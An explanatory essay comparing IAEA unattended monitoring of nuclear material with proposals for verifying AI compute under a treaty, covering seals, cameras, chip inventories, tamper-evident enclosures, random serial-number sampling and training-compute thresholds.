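# Monitoring nuclear material and monitoring AI compute: where the comparison breaks down

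## How does unattended nuclear monitoring work, and what would it watch in a data center?

Unattended monitoring uses instruments that stay at a site and record activity while no inspector is present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programs, has relied on it for decades. The agency uses seals, cameras and radiation detectors to monitor uranium and plutonium in reactors, fuel plants and storage sites. Some researchers now treat this system as a precedent for a treaty on artificial intelligence, under which instruments would monitor the data centers where companies and governments build AI models.

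Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how states have checked each other's compliance with nuclear commitments and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no greater than those states have managed before. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. Krawec notes that critics have often dismissed an "IAEA for AI" on general grounds, such as differences in technology or enforcement, without examining the tools themselves. Krawec adds that many of those tools depend on measuring nuclear material.

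### What the agency tries to detect

IAEA safeguards are the technical measures the agency uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The broadest type of safeguards agreement, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in a country. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three objectives for such agreements.

The agency tries to detect three things. The first is diversion, when a state removes declared material from peaceful activities, either for weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, the agency does not have to find a bomb or prove that anyone intends to build one. The second is the misuse of declared plants. A state might, for example, irradiate undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor and take out plutonium that appears in no record. The third is material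 and plants that the state never declared. Many states have given the agency wider access to search for these under a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol.

To decide how much missing material is cause for concern, the agency uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone could make one nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also uses the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

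| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| High enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

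These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. They determine how often nuclear material needs checking. Plutonium metal could become weapon parts in little more than a week, so yearly inspections would be far too infrequent.

### One store of plutonium, from declaration to re-check

A fuel plant might store cans of plutonium oxide powder in a vault. Before the powder arrives, the state must give the agency the plant's design, including its layout and the structures that will contain the material. The plant's operator counts and measures the stock, and the agency receives an itemized list. According to Krawec, these lists give the material's type, quantity, exact location and physical form, along with any changes since the last report.

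Inspectors then check the list against the cans. They can weigh a can, measure its radiation, and send a small sample to a laboratory for chemical analysis. The agency compares the recorded amount with the measured amount, a comparison known as the material balance.

All this takes time and disrupts the plant. Containment and surveillance reduce the need to repeat it in full at every visit. Containment means the walls, containers and other structures that prevent anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance means the information that inspectors or recording devices collect about the item and its surroundings. Together they preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has changed or replaced an item since it was verified. *Containment and surveillance* (1997), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States,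 treats the two as the technical means of keeping that continuity between inspections.

So the inspector shuts the vault and seals it. A safeguards seal shows afterwards whether someone has opened the vault, but it does little to keep anyone out. The IAEA uses two types. A passive seal closes a loop of metal wire or optical fiber and has no electronics to monitor it. Inspectors identify it by a unique number and unique markings on its body. An active seal has a battery and a circuit that continuously checks the loop and logs every opening and closing. With either type, the inspector also has to examine the container and how the seal is attached, because someone could get in through a hole in the back of the container and leave the seal intact.

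A camera inside or outside the vault records who comes near. A safeguards tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, lists cameras over stores of used fuel and seals on reactor components as typical placements. Where measuring the material again would be difficult, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, so that it can rely on one if the other fails.

Detectors can also follow material that inspectors cannot reach. An early example is the Canadian CANDU reactor. Operators refuel it while it is running, so inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the storage pool. From the late 1970s, as Whitlock recounts in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences*, Canadian researchers helped develop monitors that detect fuel leaving the core and counters that tally the bundles on their way to the pool. In the plutonium plant, a radiation detector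 at a doorway could similarly register material as someone carries it through.

The IAEA calls such equipment an unattended monitoring system. It runs continuously, takes measurements without an inspector, and shows signs of any tampering. Its sensors feed a cabinet that holds the recording, power management and communications equipment. If the state agrees, the system also sends its data to an IAEA office. Authentication assures the agency that the data are genuine and come from a particular instrument, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading them. The instruments also report on their own condition, so that staff can notice a fault or attempted tampering in time to act. The system keeps a backup of all data on site. If someone compromises a component on which this security depends, the agency can no longer base its conclusions on that instrument's data.

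Some installations also compare the operator's declared movements with the sensor readings almost as they happen. If the two agree, the software can notify the operator that an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of used fuel shut, may go ahead.

When inspectors return to the vault, they examine the seal, review the camera footage and compare both with the operator's account. A broken seal or a gap in the footage does not prove that anyone took plutonium. A worker may have broken the seal by accident or in an emergency. The agency measures the material to determine whether any is missing.

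A recent example of that order of work comes from Iran. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the first aim of a visit would be to see whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The agency estimated that before the US and Israeli attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities.

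The IAEA's monitoring system is small for the number of sites it covers. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported the agency's figures for 2025, from a video shown at the symposium in November 2026: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals verified. The agency's annual Safeguards Statement for 2024 counted more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Together, these figures work out to between two and three verifications a year and about one camera for the average site. Coverage varies by site, because a laboratory with a few grams of uranium needs far less attention than a plant full of plutonium. Still, most sites have no inspector on most days, and the instruments and seals cover the time between visits.

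### AI chips, FLOP and training runs

A data center is a building full of networked computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. In one built for AI, most of the calculating is done by AI chips, also called accelerators, which perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Their capacity to calculate is called compute. The data center also contains ordinary processors, memory, data storage and network equipment. Krawec proposes that operators list all of this equipment, including the AI chips, in a hardware inventory report modeled on the list of cans in the vault, but rates the idea's current feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand such a report.

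A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on such a chip. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measure its speed. NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, performs very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in AI work. Because data centers mix older and newer chips, analysts often express a data center's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute.

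A chip's workload is what it is running at a given moment. The two workloads that matter most for an AI treaty are training and inference. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the many billions of numbers that determine how it responds, as the model works through data. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can do either, and they can also run work unrelated to AI, such as some scientific simulations.

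A compute agreement would forbid or restrict some of this work. Baker imagines leading AI states agreeing that an independent safety auditor must approve in advance any training run with certain high-risk characteristics, such as using more compute than some high threshold. States would have to revise the threshold over time, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

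Suppose the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second and would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 would need about 290 days. The rule therefore limits the product of the number of chips, their speed and the time they spend on one run.

Other rules would concern the model itself, not just the quantity of computing. In Baker's two examples, developers would have to stop training a model once its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective test, or use specified safety measures when training models for autonomous weapons.

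The violations that nuclear inspectors look for have rough counterparts in AI computing. An operator could move declared chips to a secret site, run a forbidden training job in a declared data center, or build a data center that it never declared. The verifier, the party that checks the operator's claims, could use seals and cameras to monitor the hardware. Sensors outside the chips could record side channels, which are physical traces of computing such as power draw or electromagnetic emission. The verifier could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result, a check known as re-execution.

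### Five assumptions behind the nuclear method

The routine at the plutonium vault depends mainly on five facts about plutonium that usually go unstated. Each needs to be compared with computing separately, because a data center could match plutonium on one and differ on another.

1. The dangerous thing is a substance, and nobody can copy it. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and a state that wants more has to irradiate more uranium in a reactor and separate out the product. A stock of 8 kg does not become 16 kg because someone has learned what is in it. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on the places where the material is made, used and stored.

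2. The amount of the substance measures the danger. This is what gives the significant quantity its meaning. The agency can set a goal in kilograms, choose instruments and inspection schedules to match, and apply the same figure to a research laboratory and a large fuel plant.

3. The substance emits a signal of its own. Plutonium gives off radiation whatever the operator writes in the records, and a detector can register it without the operator's help. Shielding can weaken the signal, but the operator cannot switch the source off.

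4. Misuse requires moving or transforming the substance. Plutonium oxide in a sealed can is not a weapon. Someone has to take it out of the vault, convert it to metal and shape it, which is why a seal on the door and a camera in the corridor are useful at all. The conversion time measures the warning that these steps allow.

5. Whatever a state takes stays missing. If 8 kg leave the vault, the vault is 8 kg short the next day and the next year, until someone puts material back. The ways of hiding a diversion that the IAEA lists all have to deal with this persistent gap. A state can falsify its records, leave dummy items in place of the real ones, or borrow material from another plant for as long as the inspectors are there. The agency can look for each of these, and even after the cameras have failed it can still go back and measure what is in the cans.

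## Do seals and cameras work on machines in daily use?

Much of the monitoring at the plutonium vault uses seals, cameras and signed data files, which do not depend on radioactivity, so inspectors could use them in a data center with few changes. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras to be fairly simple to adapt for AI chips, and they note that data centers typically have the cameras already. However, an inspector can conclude less from the same instrument when it monitors a server rack, the tall frame that holds a data center's computers.

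| Equipment | What it shows about a nuclear store | What it would show about a server rack |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | Nobody has opened the container, so the verified material is still inside | Nobody has opened the rack, so the chips and cables are as the inspector left them; the chips may have run anything since |
| Camera | Who came near the material and what they carried away | Who opened the rack and what they carried; the footage looks the same whatever the chips compute |
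| Tamper-indicating enclosure | Nobody has altered the detector's electronics | Nobody has altered the sensor, or the chip if the enclosure surrounds it |
| Signed data | A reading came from a particular instrument and nobody changed it | The same, if the verifier controls the instrument |
| Battery backup | The record continues through a power cut, when someone could still move material | The record continues through a power cut, when the chips cannot compute but someone could still swap them |
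| Self-diagnosis | The instrument was working, so an empty log means that nothing happened | The instrument was working, so an empty log means that nobody touched the rack |
| Remote transmission | Inspectors learn of an opening before their next visit | The same, but the outgoing link could also leak the operator's secrets |

AI chips can already sign their own data. NVIDIA's confidential computing feature uses a secret key held in hardware to sign a record of the software loaded onto a chip, and an auditor can check the operator's logs against the signatures. Petrie and Aarne described an early version that covered a single server. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in 2026, extends the feature to a rack of 72 chips. But the operator owns the chips that do the signing, whereas the IAEA controls its own instruments. Petrie and Aarne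 note that NVIDIA did not claim its early version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The operator could also run other software that keeps no such record.

Remote transmission is harder too, because a data center holds trade secrets and customers' data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches a system for two rival states. Some of its sensors would check the servers for suspicious radio or sound emissions and send the verifier only an alarm. Cankaya also expects some alarms to be ambiguous. A mismatch in the records might come from cheating, a software fault, or a cosmic ray that flips a bit of memory, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating it.

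### Racks that staff keep opening

A cask of used reactor fuel can stay shut for years because nobody has a reason to open it. But in a large data center, parts fail every day and staff open racks to replace them.

Faulty chips interrupted the training of Meta's Llama 3 model 148 times over a 54-day period, or about 2.7 times a day, according to Meta's 2024 report. The training used 16,384 H100 chips. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 17 interruptions a day.

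Newer estimates that include other kinds of failure are higher. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, cites an estimate of one failure roughly every 30 minutes at 100,000 chips, or 48 a day. *MCCL* (2026) gives a similar figure for network links alone, with one failure about every 26 minutes among 100,000 links that each last five years on average. Both figures are projections, while Meta's is a count from a real training run. Not every failure requires someone to open a rack. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), which reuses Meta's data, attributes 78 percent of failures to hardware and predicts that newer, more complex machines will fail more often.

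An estimate of 17 repairs a day seems about right, given figures from two other operators. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that engineers on a cluster of thousands of chips cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by tackling recurring faults. If these percentages refer to servers of eight chips, a site with 100,000 chips would have 8 to 21 failures a day at IBM's rate and 12 or 13 at the lower BlueLM rate.

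How often someone breaks a seal depends on how much it encloses. The table below assumes that failures are spread evenly and that each one requires breaking the seal once.

| One seal encloses | Seals on a site of 100,000 chips | Average time between openings at 17 a day | At 48 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single chip | 100,000 | 16 years | 6 years |
| A server of 8 chips | 12,500 | 2 years | 9 months |
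| A rack of 72 chips | about 1,390 | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The whole building | 1 | 85 minutes | 30 minutes |

Even at the lower rate, inspectors who sealed every server would have to check and replace about 6,200 seals a year at this one site, roughly a quarter of the IAEA's worldwide total.

Each repair is also a chance to cheat. A technician could install an altered board, add a cable, or remove a working chip by claiming it is broken. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last of these by counting broken chips as working until an international body has certified their destruction. It would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. At 17 failures a day, a dishonest operator could collect enough "broken" H100s for such a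 cluster in one day. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips, so the operator would need to keep spares on site, and those would need monitoring too.

An operator could reduce the number of openings by leaving failed machines where they are. If inspectors allowed supervised repairs once a month, and each faulty chip put its whole eight-chip server out of action, about 4,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, or 4 percent, would be idle by the end of the month. Operators already need some spare capacity. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects, from two and a half years of error data from a US research system, that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to handle chip failures. Monthly repairs would increase that requirement, but the increase looks acceptable for a state that wants the treaty to work.

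Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the seals. Cankaya thinks full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, if it ever comes, partly because an attacker can practice in secret on a replica. The proposed system therefore uses cameras, sensors or even guards to monitor continuously who enters the building and which devices they touch, and treats seals as an extra layer for occasional spot checks. Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful. They accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of the chips in a data center without detection. Their argument is strong where a violation needs thousands of altered chips, as a very large training run would, but weaker where one altered part, such as a hidden cable, would be enough.

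### A forbidden program needs no door

If every seal holds and the cameras miss nothing, the verifier knows that the same chips are in the same racks, with the same cables. That would be nearly enough at the plutonium vault, but a chip can do forbidden work without leaving its rack. The program arrives over the network, and a link of 100 gigabits per second, a common speed at the edge of a data center, can carry a gigabyte of code in less than a tenth of a second.

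Nuclear practice offers little help with monitoring machines in daily use. Baker, who is otherwise optimistic about the comparison, notes that nuclear arms control never had to verify how anyone used information technology and has no obvious analogue to that task.

Seals and cameras would still be needed to protect the instruments that monitor the computing itself. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that record the traffic entering and leaving a data center. They assume that someone is physically monitoring the site so that no traffic can bypass the recorder, but they do not try to work out how to do this. A seal on a cable duct or a camera in a server hall would be useful there.

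### Chips kept powered off

The nuclear method applies almost unchanged to chips that are not supposed to run at all. Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch off AI hardware if the international body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about how the hardware is being used. Inspectors or another approved mechanism must then continually verify that it stays off.

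A chip without power cannot run a program, so its network connection no longer matters and no one needs to open the racks for repairs. Inspectors could confirm that the chips are genuine, disconnect the power cables, seal the power switches and racks, and leave a camera and a power meter running. To use the chips, someone would have to reconnect the power or carry the chips away, and either would leave physical evidence.

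But the warning time is much shorter than the week or so that plutonium metal allows. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would reach that total in about seven hours. A seal checked once a month would reveal such a run too late to stop it. The site would need an on-site inspector or a seal that sends an alarm immediately, and other states would need to be ready to act on the warning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips leaves less time to stop a state that openly breaks the agreement. They considered having the chips destroyed but preferred to preserve the benefits of permitted uses.

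Switching off also costs a data center much more than sealing costs a fuel store. The owner of stored plutonium expects it to sit unused, while an idle AI chip earns nothing and soon becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues present the shutdown as a fallback until monitoring technology matures.

### An enclosure around the chip

Other proposals would put both the seal and the monitor around the chip itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design called FlexHEG. A secure enclosure would hold each AI chip, or a small group of chips, together with its memory and a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions for the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check the work against agreed rules and sign a statement of the result without sending the data itself to the verifier.

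If someone tried to break in, sensors in the enclosure would trigger the device to erase its secret keys, including the signing key. The chip could then no longer produce statements that a verifier would accept. The device could optionally also blow many microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. According to Petrie and Aarne, verifying past work requires only that tampering with many devices would leave evidence. A promise about future work requires a device that disables the chip, because a state that has decided to break the treaty openly will not care about a broken seal.

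This design addresses both difficulties with ordinary seals. The monitor sits in the path of the program, so it can examine how the chip is used. Because the enclosure surrounds only one chip, it also stays closed during most repairs elsewhere in the rack. But staff cannot repair anything inside it, and a false alarm could destroy a chip worth about $31,000 at 2025 prices. The enclosure must also let out a lot of heat, since an H100 can draw 700 watts.

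Engineers have built smaller enclosures of this kind for other purposes. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Whether the four could withstand an attack by a state is unknown. Such enclosures usually depend on a battery-powered circuit that checks them continuously, and Immler, Obermaier and colleagues report that the drawbacks of this design have often hampered adoption. Engineers can instead derive the secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so that damaging the wall destroys the key. This needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

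For AI chips, only parts of the design exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements. A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) demonstrated a tamper response in which a detonator inside a modified heatsink destroys the chip. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and a job notice posted by jonathan h sought engineers to design and prototype them. Demand may come from security as well as from treaties. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection of AI chips in the areas that hold model weights, but does not specify the mechanism.

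*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places FlexHEG among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It is also still unknown how much passing all of a chip's data through a second processor would slow the chip down. Ansari argues for the IAEA's standard, under which tampering has to leave evidence but need not be impossible. That standard would make the enclosure easier to build. Even so, Petrie and Aarne estimated that new chips with built-in protection would take roughly four to eight years from the start of design work to replace unprotected ones in leading AI development. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be quicker, but it might make it easier for an attacker to separate the monitor from the chip.

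## Can chips be counted as plutonium is weighed?

Seals and enclosures can only protect chips that the verifier knows about. To notice missing chips, the verifier also needs to know how many there should be. The IAEA's figures for plutonium come from measurements, which always have some error. Chips can be counted individually and carry serial numbers, so an inventory of them can be exact. It is much harder to say how many missing chips would matter.

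### Why a plutonium plant rarely balances

Inspectors calculate the material balance of a plant over a set period, often a year:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and ends with 212 kg. The balance leaves 8 kg unaccounted for, which is one significant quantity. Someone may have taken it, it may be stuck in pipes and filters, or the instruments may have read a little high when the plutonium came in and a little low when it went out.

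If the measurements have a combined error of 1 percent of the 1,000 kg the plant handles, the balance has a standard deviation of 10 kg. Even if nobody takes anything, the balance will be off by more than 10 kg about one year in three. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below 1.645 standard deviations, or about 16 kg. Error can also hide part of a real loss, so to set off the alarm 95 percent of the time, a loss has to exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of about 33 kg, or four significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm only about one time in five.

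An error of 1 percent is realistic for some plants. The IAEA publishes target values for the error of each measurement method. According to *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials*, a page from ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, the agency starts from more than 30 years of its own measurements, paired with the values that states declared. The error is much smaller than 1 percent for good chemical analysis and can be much larger for radiation measurements of scrap and waste. For the whole balance, the agency expects an error of about 1 percent at plants that separate plutonium from used fuel and about 0.5 percent at plants that make plutonium into new fuel. At 0.5 percent, the detectable loss in the example falls to about 16 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg, the error would have to be below 0.25 percent.

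Losses are harder to detect at larger plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. With a 1 percent measurement error, the smallest detectable loss there would be about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

More frequent balances make sudden theft easier to detect. The plant in the example handles about 83 kg a month, so a monthly balance with the same percentage error could detect a loss of less than 3 kg. Slow theft is harder to detect. Random errors partly cancel over twelve months, which would lower the detectable yearly loss to between 9 and 10 kg. But a badly calibrated scale is wrong in the same direction every month, and if all the error were of that kind, the detectable yearly loss would still be 33 kg. This is one reason the agency also needs its seals and cameras.

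### Checking serial numbers at random

Some nuclear material comes in countable units too, such as fuel assemblies and sealed cans. At a site that handles only these, the balance should be exactly zero, and any other result means a mistake or a missing item. A data center resembles this kind of site. If the records show 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,999, measurement error can't explain the missing chip.

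Baker describes a procedure in which inspectors check a sample of chips instead of all of them. They pick serial numbers at random from the declared list, and the operator has to produce each chip. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 298 checks all find nothing wrong is 0.99<sup>298</sup>, or about 5 percent. So about 300 checks will reveal that chips are missing with 95 percent probability, whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million.

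Inspectors must check far more chips to detect smaller losses. One percent of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored clusters to 16. To detect the loss of 16 chips at the same site with the same confidence, inspectors would have to check about 17,000.

The procedure also has to stop an operator from moving chips to fool the inspectors. The operator could claim to have just shipped out whichever chips the inspectors asked to see, so Baker suggests a minimum time that chips must stay at a site. Inspectors would also count the chips in the server rooms and read some of their serial numbers to find unlisted chips. A printed number is easy to copy onto a dummy, so a secret key inside the chip would be better proof of identity.

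Baker extended the sampling to all the world's AI chips with this formula:

*checks per year = F × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)*

Here *p* is the desired probability of detection, *M* the number of chips a violation needs, *N* the total number of chips and *F* the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the sampling. Baker assumed 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Inspectors would then need to make 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. Baker estimated that the IAEA examines roughly 140,000 items and about 25,000 seals a year.

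### A training run is chips multiplied by time

The estimate depends on *M*, the number of chips that a violation needs. The equivalent for plutonium is the significant quantity, eight kilograms, which is enough for one weapon however long a state holds it. The physics of a chain reaction limits how far this amount can be reduced. A training run doesn't require a fixed number of chips, because an operator can use fewer chips for longer.

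An H100 running at 40 percent of full speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second. A calculation posted with *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* on the forum LessWrong uses the same 40 percent figure and finds that 20,000 H100s would perform 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in four months. At this speed per chip, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days or 9,600 for 30 days.

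This flexibility does not increase the number of chips inspectors have to sample each year. If the operator finishes in a month instead of a year, inspectors have to sample twelve times as often, but the operator also needs twelve times as many chips, so each round of sampling can be a twelfth of the size. The yearly total depends only on the number of chips multiplied by the time the operator takes.

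The total depends heavily on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research organization Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This count seems to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total. The table below treats each H100-equivalent as one chip and applies Baker's formula, again for a 90 percent chance of detection.

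| Training threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 90-day run | H100s needed for a 30-day run | Random checks a year, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 320,000 | 960,000 | 590 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 96,000 | 5,900 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 9,600 | 59,000 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 320 | 960 | 590,000 |

Baker estimates that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, even the 590,000 checks in the last row would take up less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The number of inspectors needed would be a bigger problem, since the checks would come to more than three times Baker's estimate of the IAEA's yearly workload.

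Like seals and cameras, these checks cannot detect a forbidden model that the operator trains on declared chips in their declared racks.

### The threshold keeps moving

Proposed thresholds for training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues drafted a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with approval and monitoring required above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A 2025 proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre would set a cap at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Part of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, but, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

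Better algorithms will make any figure the states choose out of date. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would take an eighth as much in two years. A 90-day run would then need about 400 chips instead of 3,200, and about 50 after four years. The agency has kept the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg for decades, whereas a change as fast as this would cut it to 1 kg in two years.

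Newer figures also suggest fast progress, though they do not measure this rate directly. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips account for some of that, and a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they call near-frontier, took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. xAI's Grok 4, also released in summer 2025, took about a hundred times as much, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Algorithms do not explain the whole gap, because the two models were not equally capable and small models can learn from the output of large ones. But a limit based on the largest runs would have missed gpt-oss-120B, even though it was not far behind.

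The limit of 16 H100-equivalents shows how a treaty can turn a rule about FLOP into something inspectors can count. Sixteen H100s at the same speed would pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, or roughly two with the faster 8-bit arithmetic that some developers now use for training. If algorithms improved eightfold, the 16 chips could do the equivalent of a 10<sup>24</sup> run in about seven months, and the treaty would have to lower the limit to two chips to restore the five-year margin.

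Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Counting chips cannot help with that part of the treaty. The restriction on training might by itself slow the research somewhat, because many ideas for better algorithms need large experiments.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what threshold each kind of enforcement stops working. They argue that tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones can continue at low thresholds, although at greater cost, because the verifier follows each chip individually. They think the search for hidden chips would stop working first. The table is consistent with their point about cost, since each tenfold cut in the threshold means ten times as many checks.

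### Is plutonium rare and compute everywhere?

The IAEA has a great deal of nuclear material to monitor, which counters the common objection to the nuclear comparison that nuclear material is rare while computers are everywhere. At the end of 2024, it had 240,530 significant quantities under safeguards. Most of this is plutonium in used reactor fuel, and a state would have to separate the plutonium from the fuel before it could make a weapon.

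Separated plutonium is also plentiful. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts 430 tonnes that are not directly available for weapons, or almost 54,000 significant quantities, in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Only 165 tonnes of it are under international safeguards or monitoring. Declared civilian plutonium grew by about 5 tonnes in a year, enough for more than 600 weapons, according to the Panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

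Compute can be measured on a similar scale by the number of forbidden training runs it could perform. In one year, 20.2 million H100-equivalents could complete about 255,000 runs at the stricter threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about 25,000 at the looser threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The first figure is about equal to the number of significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, and the second is about a tenth of that number. The comparison is rough, since a weapon and a training run are different dangers, but it does not support the idea that nuclear material is scarcer.

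Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. So a verifier could begin with a handful of large owners. But ownership does not reveal who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the count assigns rented chips to the cloud company, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have rented nearly all of theirs.

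The objection is right that chips are easier to get than plutonium. Nobody can openly buy 8 kg of plutonium, but many ordinary companies could afford 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls. Even if all of them were A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s, they would be enough for ten simultaneous 90-day runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

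Growth is an even larger difference. The IAEA had 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards in 2023, so the total rose by 2 percent in a year. Growth since 2014, when the IAEA (2015) counted just over 193,500, has also averaged about 2 percent a year. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70 percent of the capacity at the end of a year was added during that year. A nuclear plant's yearly balance may start from an old, well-measured stock, but a count of chips would depend almost entirely on accurate records of new deliveries.

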